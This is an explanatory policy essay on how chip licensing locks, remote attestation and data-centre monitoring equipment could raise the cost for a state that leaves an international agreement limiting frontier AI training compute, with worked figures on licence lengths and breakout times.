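# Hardware locks and embedded monitoring as a cost of leaving an AI agreement

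## What happens to monitored chips when a state leaves an AI agreement

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems, but none is in force. The drafts all limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and they place inspectors and monitoring equipment in the data centres where the computing happens. They also face the same difficulty when a state decides to leave. The state gives notice and the inspectors eventually go home, but the data centres remain, with their chips installed and the power connected.

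One proposal is to build chips that run only while several governments keep approving them, or to install equipment beside the chips that reports how they are used and can shut them down. A state that left the agreement would then lose the use of its chips, at least until it could get them working again. Most of this hardware is still at the research stage.

### Why the agreements control chips

Training a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capability, takes thousands of AI accelerators, which are specialised data-centre chips, working together, often for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on inspectors being able to find and count these chips, because they are expensive, specialised and needed in such large numbers. The team works at the Machine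 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that the chip supply chain is narrow. Software has no comparable bottleneck, but Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have broken the ban. The agreement measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored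 facility.

Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at half its peak rate, would pass the ceiling in under six hours and reach a hundred times that amount in a little over three weeks. The agreement lets states keep large data centres for permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, so a departing state may only need to change what its existing machines are doing.

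Some critics doubt that controlling large data centres is enough. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, argued that researchers might find a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument, since better algorithms increase what a given amount of computing can do, and their agreement restricts some research for that reason. If a state leaves, more efficient training can only hurt the remaining parties, because the departing state then has to free fewer chips.

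### Cheating, leaving and expulsion

A state can evade an agreement's limits while remaining a member by training in secret. Most work on verification addresses this case. For example, the goal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is to check that large-scale development and deployment comply with rules on models, data and code. A state that cheats in secret gains only for as long as the others do not know, so stopping it depends on detection.

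Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a model. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. The leader, if it has not already restarted on schedule, keeps its lead only if

detection delay + time to restart < the follower's catch-up time.

The catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It falls because the stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months while the frontier does not advance. Gan assumes these inputs for illustration and does not estimate them for real countries. In the baseline, monitoring with about a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

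When a state withdraws openly, the detection delay on the left-hand side of that inequality drops to zero, or below zero if the state honours a notice period, so better detection no longer helps. The outcome then depends on how fast the departing state can act and how fast the remaining parties can respond. Gan does not model this case, but the shrinking window plausibly applies here too. If an agreement lets computing power grow, a state that leaves in the third year keeps much more useful chips than it had in the first.

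An expelled state is in much the same position as one that withdraws, since it no longer has any standing in the agreement to protect. But the other parties choose the date of an expulsion, so they can prepare first and catch the state unready, whereas a state that withdraws can prepare in secret before announcing it. The MIRI agreement's remedies for a violation are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and a recommendation of "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. Expulsion is not on the list, though a state that defied all four remedies would be outside the agreement in practice.

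Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the same plan, puts about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power in large data centres that states could declare. If that is right, a state that left openly could use nearly all of its computing power, far more than it could hide for a covert project.

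### What hardware could add

A state's *exit cost* is the time, money or computing power it loses by leaving the agreement. Its *breakout time* is how long it takes, after deciding to leave, to complete an activity that the agreement forbade. Breakout time starts at the decision because a government can begin preparing well before it gives notice.

A state can face a high exit cost and still have a short breakout time, or the reverse. If a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents lost nine tenths of them on leaving, its exit cost would be enormous, but the remaining 10,000, running at half their peak rate, would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about two and a half days. If instead all its chips stopped working for a year and then recovered, the permanent loss would be small but the breakout time would be long. Breakout time matters more for an agreement meant to stop one dangerous training run,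 while exit cost matters more to a finance ministry and perhaps to a government still deciding whether to leave.

Hardware might act on these quantities by warning the remaining parties, by delaying the departing state, or by destroying the value of its chips.

Warning is the most modest of these functions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed device, the FlexHEG, in which an auditable processor inside a tamper-protected enclosure checks an AI chip's work and can restrict it. In what the paper calls a verification-based agreement, the device only proves compliance. If the proofs stop, other states retaliate by other means, most likely by ceasing to comply themselves. A state that gives proper notice has already warned the others, so this function is useful mainly against a state that starts early or skips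 the notice.

Chips can delay a departing state only if they refuse forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie describe a ruleset-based agreement, in which chips enforce common rules and accept new ones only when all or most participating states have signed the change. A departing state could not change the rules alone. If it has a chip industry, it could still leave gradually by producing chips without the enforcement device, though the others would have time to react. An earlier report in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledges that for this reason even a ruleset could not bind every participant permanently. The remaining states' chips also obey the rules, so if the departing state has secretly found a way to bypass the rules, the others may need longer to free their own chips than they would under a verification-based agreement.

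Plan A goes as far as proposing that, if the deal fails, the computing power built since it began be destroyed. Either the rival would control kill switches, or new data centres would be built in third countries. For instance, the United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's buildings without killing anyone or starting a world war. A state that lost its chips this way would have to buy or make new ones, rather than wait out a delay.

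### The withdrawal articles

The drafts that address withdrawal in most detail rely on none of these devices. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online as a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article XV lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula from older arms-control treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice to a new international agency and, during that time, help certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it withdraws. This includes transferring every cluster above the 16-chip threshold and its advanced chipmaking equipment to agency-approved control, or making them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is pursuing superintelligence.

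MIRI's agreement of November 2025 keeps nearly all of this wording, including the 12 months, but changes who supervises. The book's draft has an Executive Council of fifteen states that decides most matters by majority. The MIRI agreement begins with a council of two, the United States and China, which acts by consensus and must approve the arrangements for controlling a departing state's chips. Article XV does not suspend a departing member's seat, so on a plain reading, if China or the United States were leaving, it could veto where its own chips went.

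Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the disarmament terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year. They also cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. In an online exchange about the agreement, one of its drafters said they did not have much confidence in the particular withdrawal terms, citing a lack of expertise, and expected them to be heavily negotiated. The drafter hoped that leaving would look unattractive because members would deny AI chips to outsiders or disrupt their projects. That seems a fair expectation for a country that imports its chips, but a weaker one for the two countries the agreement is built around, which would start with very large stocks of chips.

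Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, derives a much shorter notice period of four months from a scenario in which a non-signatory acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction to date took around four months, so a signatory should be free of its obligations within about that time if it is to stay ahead. This period protects the state that leaves, whereas MIRI's 12 months protect the states that remain. Finke also assumes that signatories cannot halt each other's AI development, and concludes that reputation would be the main thing keeping a great power in compliance. If that assumption holds, neither notice period lengthens breakout time unless the departing state chooses to respect it.

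### What would make the certificate true

Article XV calls for a certificate, which would have to state that the departing government is unable to train a dangerous model even once the agreement no longer binds it. Removing or destroying the chips would make that true, but either step requires the state's cooperation throughout the notice period, and a state that is leaving in order to train has strong reason to withhold it. The article therefore works best on a government that is leaving for another reason, such as the cost of inspections or a quarrel with the other parties. If a government wants the chips, the missing certificate is a warning, backed by the threat of Protective Actions.

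The monitoring in these drafts would not fill the gap, because so much of it depends on inspectors being present. The MIRI agreement relies at first on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to put on them. Under the book's draft, owners must power off any chips whose use the agency cannot verify, and inspectors or approved equipment then confirm that the chips stay off, but someone can switch them on again once the inspectors have left the country.

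The remaining option is chips that stay in the country but cannot run without permission from abroad. Scher and colleagues mention this in their notes for parties worried about withdrawal. The two powers could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or every new chip could carry a lock that needs continuing approval from several parties. They adopt neither in their own text, which uses only what they call "minimal deterrence methods".

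Such locks would impose a real cost on leaving only if three conditions all hold. First, most of the state's chips must carry them, which is hard to ensure because both drafts let stocks below the 16-chip threshold stay outside monitored facilities. A thousand such stocks, pooled after exit, would pass the 10^24 ceiling in about a day and a half at half their peak rate. Second, the keys must lie outside the departing state's control. Aarne and Petrie describe operating licences, which are signed permissions that a chip needs to keep running. The government of the country where the chip runs would issue them, so they might work well against smugglers but would not constrain the government itself. Third, the key holders must be willing to withhold the keys, and preferably have a lawful basis for doing so.

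Once a state leaves the agreement, the locks must resist tampering by a state that has the chips, employs capable engineers and no longer admits inspectors. The state must also have no quick way to replace the chips, either from its own factories or from a hidden stockpile.

A departing state needs only one of these conditions to fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar point, that verification is only as robust as the weakest part of the scheme. Breakout time is roughly the length of the training run plus the time the state needs to get enough working chips by the fastest route. If defeating the locks would take two years but domestic factories could deliver enough unlocked chips in eight months, the locks would delay the start of training by eight months.

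## Chips that stop working when a licence runs out

An operating licence works like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. It allows the chip a set amount of work, which runs down as the chip operates, and only the holder of a signing key can add more. If a state leaves an agreement and the other parties stop signing, its chips use up their remaining allowance and then slow down or stop.

Two reports of January 2024 applied the idea to AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module that would block a chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing its licence key. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a similar scheme called "offline licensing". Both teams wrote mainly about American export controls, where the aim was to make smuggled chips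 useless.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the literature on 20 mechanisms and rated hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. That rating is one step above speculative on the paper's four-step scale. The ratings are based on public documents, so a chip company could have made more progress in private.

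### One licence cycle

The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero. A small circuit generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce because it serves only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the licensor, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.
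3. If the licensor approves, it signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result. This signed message is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against the licensor's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine and covers the current nonce, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation takes one off the allowance. When it reaches zero, the lock halts the part of the chip that it controls until another licence arrives.

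The public key can only check signatures, so an engineer who reads it off the chip still cannot use it to sign a new licence. Because the key is part of the wiring, the owner also cannot simply replace it with their own.

The nonce stops the owner from using the same licence twice. A licence is only data, and anyone can copy data. If the chip accepted any genuine signature, an owner could save one licence and feed it back to the chip forever. Instead the chip needs a signature on a number that it has only just generated. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand lock circuits each, all renewing twice a day for five years. They would use up about 3.65 × 10^12 nonces out of 3.4 × 10^38 possible ones, so the chance that a new nonce matches any old one is about 1 in 10^26. (The paper gives 1 in 10^25, apparently through a slip in the multiplication, but the difference has no practical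 importance.)

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs no nonce to prevent a licence from being reused. Each licence carries a serial number and the identity of one chip, and that chip accepts the licence only if the number is higher than any it has used before. The licensor can then write licences in advance, but the chip needs a memory that its owner cannot erase or rewind.

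Either way, the chip needs no permanent connection to the licensor. In the nonce design, it has to send out some numbers and receive signatures once per licence period, and it can run in complete isolation in between. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per chip, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would send about one gigabyte per renewal, which fits on a memory stick. If the network fails, Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand. Operators of isolated data centres may still object, because stolen data would be easy to hide in a file of random numbers leaving the building.

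Similar logistics already exist for software. Nvidia lets customers run a licence server that has no connection to the company, and administrators download the licences elsewhere and upload them by hand. Those licences cover Nvidia's software and do not lock the chip itself.

### Three designs for the lock

In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1 per cent of its performance. This is less disruptive than a full stop if a renewal is merely late. But a departing state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would still have the equivalent of 1,000. Running at half their peak rate, these would reach the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six years. The fallback would therefore hold back a state that wanted to compete at the frontier, but it would do little to keep a state under a low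 ceiling like MIRI's unless the chips slowed much further or stopped.

Petrie's 2025 design stops a chip from working properly when its licence runs out. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, and each runs the whole licence cycle independently. Each block also does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right by address. If the blocks halt, the calculations around them go wrong. Someone trying to bypass the licence would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them.

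The blocks take up very little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four to a gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The larger problems are in engineering. The blocks complicate the physical layout, the leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a flaw in a block could stop a chip with a valid licence.

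The FlexHEG does the same job with a single processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed the device, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how to build it. For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne recommend placing this "guarantee processor" on the path data takes in and out of the AI chip, perhaps by modifying the network card. There it can inspect the chip's work as well as block it. It could count operations across many chips, and it keeps accurate time, so a licence could expire on a calendar date. Petrie's blocks count only operations, so an idle chip keeps its unused allowance for as long as it has power.

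Petrie and Aarne also set a budget for the scheme, based on a rough guess that data-centre owners would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent if political leaders fully supported the scheme.

In Ansari's comparison, thousands of blocks provide redundancy but lie exposed across the chip, with no sealed boundary around them. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but everything then depends on it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through that processor. The slowdown could decide whether companies accept the device for frontier training, where thousands of chips exchange data constantly.

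### How long a licence should last

After the other parties stop signing new licences, a departing state can keep using its chips until the current licences expire. The length of the licence therefore determines how soon the state loses the use of its chips. Since the state can choose when to leave, it would presumably do so just after a renewal, with nearly a full licence period remaining.

The table shows how much computation a data centre could do in that period with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak rate, if the licence allows any kind of work.

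| Licence length | Computing before expiry | Multiple of the 10^24 FLOP ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 hours | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 |
| 1 day | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 |
| 1 week | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 30 |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 130 |
| 1 year | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,600 |

Even a one-day licence leaves enough time for a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's if the state has prepared everything beforehand. A daily licence imposes a very high exit cost, because the state loses its computing power within a day, but it does almost nothing to lengthen the breakout time for a run near the ceiling. Licences would have to last only a few hours to protect a ceiling that low. Weekly licences would be short enough to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes this data centre a little over three weeks.

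Short licences make outages dangerous. If the licensor's systems fail, or someone cuts the connection, every chip that depends on them stops when its licence runs out, including those of states that have kept to the agreement. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore contact by another route. The worst case is losing the signing key, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

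Existing chips may also require long licences. In Petrie's 2024 design, the safest way to record a used licence is to permanently set one bit in the chip's fuse memory, and Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If a chip has a working life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days with 100 free bits, or three months with 20. Alternatively, the chip could request a fresh signature each time it starts, as in the nonce design, but this would make the system more complicated.

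A state that plans to leave could also stockpile licences. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is a little over six days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Ten unused licences would give a departing state about two more months. Petrie proposes that the licensor issue new licences for a chip only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones. The nonce design largely avoids the problem, because nobody can sign a number that the chip has not generated yet. The owner could still ask for renewals early and let the allowance build up, so the licensor would need to limit how much it grants.

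In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off. A state that left the agreement would therefore have to keep every chip powered, and any chip that needed a restart would be unusable unless the state had a saved licence for it. Large training runs last for weeks and faults are common during them, so the state would probably get less out of its final licences than the table suggests.

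Each licence in the 2024 design states its own allowance, so the licensor could issue monthly licences in quiet years and switch to daily ones when a state gave notice of withdrawal. This would help only if the older licences ran out during the notice period. Monthly licences would do so easily under the 12-month period in MIRI's draft, and also under a 90-day period like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but six-month licences would be too long for a 90-day period.

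### Permission to run and rules about the work

The figures in the table assume a bare licence, which lets a chip run but doesn't restrict what it runs. A chip with a week left on such a licence can spend that week serving customers or training a forbidden model.

A ruleset closes this gap. If a guarantee processor blocks large training runs on the chip, it keeps blocking them after the state leaves the agreement, until the licence expires and the chip stops working. The state therefore has no period in which its chips run without restrictions, unless it defeats the device.

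With bare licences, each day added to protect against outages also gives a state that leaves the agreement another day of unrestricted training. With a ruleset, licences could last for months without giving that state any forbidden computing, and an accidental interruption would do far less harm. The drawback is that the ruleset has to detect forbidden training even if the operator disguises it, whereas Petrie's security blocks only need to count.

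Some designs fall in between. Petrie and Aarne describe a licence built into the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it, which the licensor renews only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip's recent work was within the rules. This gives members a good reason to comply, because they lose the next renewal if they break the rules. It does not deter a state in its last licence period, which does not expect another renewal. Petrie also suggests that later versions of the security blocks could accept licences for particular models or approved tasks only, but no one has worked that out in detail.

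### Expiry and commands

The remaining parties could also try to switch the chips off by sending them a command, as with the kill switches in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. A command takes effect at once, and members would not need to keep renewing licences, but it works only if it reaches the chips. Petrie rejects the approach for chips in unknown places, since an owner can disconnect them from the internet and shield them from radio signals. A departing state could keep its chips running without hiding them, by disconnecting them on the day it left.

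Petrie's blocks work as a deadman's switch, which acts when a signal stops. If a departing state cuts the line to a licensed chip, it also blocks the renewals that the chip needs to keep working. The remaining parties need no access to the country and no working channel to the chips. They must wait for the current licence to expire, though, whereas a shutdown command could stop the chips sooner.

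The two approaches also fail differently when a key is stolen. An intruder who steals the key to a disabling command can shut down data centres anywhere. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when it said that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that requiring them would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). An intruder who steals a licensing key can only keep chips running after they should have stopped. That would ruin the scheme as an exit cost, but it would not shut down any data centres. To do that, the attacker would have to destroy the keys or block renewals until the licences ran out.

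So Nvidia's objection is weaker against licences than against commands, but it still applies. Ansari rates remote disablement, which includes withholding a licence, as technically requiring R&D. Its political feasibility is rated speculative, because many states would refuse to give others such leverage.

### Feature locks and a licensing bill

The most similar commercial product is Intel On Demand, which keeps some features of Intel's processors locked until the customer has a licence for them. Ansari reports that the RAND team cited it as a commercially viable product similar to their own scheme. It shows that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a licence, but locking an optional feature is a much easier task. A customer has little reason to attack the lock when the feature's price is modest, whereas a government that has just lost its data centres would have a strong reason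 to. CNAS says that chipmakers do not usually design commercial versions of this technology to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, reports Infobae, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster, a physicist who used to design chips, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips from booting without a proper export licence. His plan goes further than the Chip Security Act, which would locate chips without disabling them and which congressional leaders have approved for the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

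Foster's party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the bill should at least get a hearing. The bill is meant to stop smuggling. If a chip checks its licence only when it connects or starts up, a smuggled chip would be useless from the beginning, but a chip already running in a state that leaves the agreement could keep working until its next restart. For the licence to act as a cost of leaving, it would have to run out while the chip is working.

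### Years to build and years to replace

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips with adequate hardware security. Ansari cites the same team's estimate that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had that security. Together, the two steps would take five and a half to eight years.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that locked chips would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins active work. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, which they call a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. If work began in January 2027, the replacement would be complete between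 late 2030 and late 2034. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since Onni Aarne worked on both.

Chips too old for frontier work are still usable. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip carried a lock from some date on, and nobody discarded the old ones, unlocked chips would make up about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. At 4 per cent, a state with a million H100-equivalents would have 40,000 unlocked, enough to pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 14 hours at half their peak rate.

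The unlocked share shrinks only because new locked chips keep arriving. Petrie and Aarne point out that replacement would take longer if the growth in computing power slowed, and some agreements aim to slow it. If an agreement froze the number of chips when it took effect, the unlocked ones would keep their share until they wore out. To reduce that share sooner, the parties would have to fit locks to chips already in use or remove those chips.

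Fitting locks afterwards might also be quicker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, while most of the other mechanisms they studied would need years of research first. But Petrie and Aarne note that an attached device may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip than one built in at the factory.

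A firmware update would be the fastest way to add licensing. In 2024 Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six months for a sturdier version and about a year to deployment. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary features. It runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it can reject versions older than a stored minimum. Once an owner had installed the licensing firmware and raised that minimum, the chip would no longer accept the old, unlocked version. But the owner has to take both steps, and a state that was thinking of leaving the agreement would have good reason to delay them.

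## Remote attestation and monitoring equipment in data centres

If an agreement added licensing through firmware updates, the other parties would need to check that chip owners had installed the updates. The parties could do this from abroad by remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of its identity and the software it runs. Cloud customers already use attestation to check that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent.

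An agreement's members would also need to know what the chips are computing. Researchers have proposed surrounding the chips with meters, cameras and network equipment to find out. Most of this equipment only observes, so a state that leaves the agreement could unplug it and keep its chips running.

### How a chip reports on itself

The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip, usually by burning it into tiny fuses, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each chip has its own key, so a valid signature identifies the chip that made it.

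When the chip starts up, a small piece of permanent code measures the firmware before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from the firmware, and changing even one bit of the firmware produces a completely different hash. The firmware then measures the next piece of software in the same way, and the chip keeps the results where later software cannot overwrite them.

To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip signs this number together with its stored measurements and sends them back as a report. As with the nonce in a licence, the random number stops the owner from replaying an old report. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

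NVIDIA includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data centres. A program on each server collects the measurements, the chip signs them, and an online service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware. The operator receives a pass or fail result once a day or on demand. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An H100, from the older Hopper generation, can report its temperature and usage through the service but cannot use it to attest to its firmware.

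If a chip passes remote attestation, it is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, provided nobody has extracted the private key. An inspector who only counts servers learns less. US prosecutors allege that people diverting servers to China used replicas to fool inspections, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica has no key, so it could not produce a valid attestation report.

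### A training run across thousands of chips

Attestation of this kind does not reveal what a chip is working on, because the same approved firmware can be used to run customer services or to train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at RAND, suggests that chips could also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. It lists as unsolved the problem of using trusted system software to establish which code a chip ran, and where the models and data were, even if the operator tries to disguise them.

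Even an accurate log from one chip would show very little about a large training run. An H100 running at half its peak rate completes about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so about 780 of them would reach the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in that time. Each chip's log would show only an ordinary month's work. The verifier therefore has to combine the records of all the chips and make sure that none are missing.

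In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier confirms that the register is accurate, and the two then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The lower the ceiling on the size of a run, the more accurate the accounts must be. In a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take up 0.8 per cent of a month's computing, or less than 0.3 per cent if the operator spread it over three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 78 per cent of the month, which should show up even in crude accounts. Compute accounting is much better suited to an agreement that limits only the largest runs than to one with MIRI's low ceiling.

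### Equipment beside the chips

Another problem with on-chip features is that states may not trust chips that a rival designed or manufactured. Baker's team therefore also considers equipment outside the chip, which both sides could inspect before installation. Their full scheme has six layers: the chip's own security features, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend the layers to be largely independent, so that each could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and a failure in one need not undermine the others.

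A network tap copies the data passing between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, so the traffic contains much evidence about the job. Analysts would compare this evidence with what the operator had declared. Engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, but the strongest kinds need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Nobody has yet shown how to use all the traffic in a cluster to confirm that the cluster ran only the declared job.

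Power meters are simpler, and data centres already have them, but they provide less information. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, so a run of that size would change the reading by less than 0.2 per cent. Power readings alone are also not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would cause false alarms.

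Software that combines power readings with data on network traffic and chip usage is better at identifying AI training. In one set of tests, it did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work.

Cameras and seals are mainly meant to keep the chips in place. Under Scher and Thiergart's low-technology approach, inspectors visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Seals on the racks and cables would show whether anyone had tampered with them between visits. This could begin immediately, but only if states let inspectors in.

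None of this equipment confirms that a declared job is what the operator says it is. The verifier can check this by rerunning part of the job. The operator hands over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different points in training. The verifier picks a stretch between two saved copies, repeats the work on a separate set of chips, and checks that the result matches. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on another machine, so the check has to allow for small differences without leaving room for cheating. Baker's team also warns that an operator could write code and data specifically to pass a partial rerun, and lists tests for this among the research still to do.

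The operator would hand over some of its most valuable secrets, so the chips that repeat the work must be in a place that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a mutually verified data centre for this purpose, and specialised verification hardware in ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

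Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites without losing much efficiency. If the effort began in January 2027, it would finish at the start of 2032, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range for replacing existing chips with locked ones. So monitoring equipment may not be much quicker to introduce than locks, at least if it has to satisfy a suspicious rival.

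Baker's team gives no such date in its main findings. It expects that states could evade the on-chip and off-chip layers until research progresses substantially, while whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Most of the money would go on making and installing sensors and on building small trusted clusters for the analysis. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

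### Finding a chip by its response time

A verifier can also estimate where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip and receives the signed reply 4 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. In practice the limit is nearer 400 kilometres, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed. Shenzhen, in southern China, is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through fibre.

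A slow reply is harder to interpret. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, so it might be in Beijing, or in Singapore on a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the method can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Verifiers therefore need trusted servers fairly close to every declared site. They also need the chip to sign quickly, since each millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance.

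The signature ties the reply to a particular chip. Scher and Thiergart note that someone who extracted the private key could fake the chip's location. A small device in Singapore could then sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen.

According to TRT World, Nvidia has built a feature that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It began as an optional software update, intended first for Blackwell chips.

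Location checks are useful against smuggling because smuggled chips have to move. But a state leaving an AI agreement can train its model in a data centre it has already declared, where a location check would give the same result before and after it left. The checks would help only if the state moved chips to an undeclared site beforehand.

### How much warning monitoring gives

During a notice period, the other parties need monitoring to confirm that the departing state is not already training a forbidden model. If the state removes the equipment early, that also warns the other parties.

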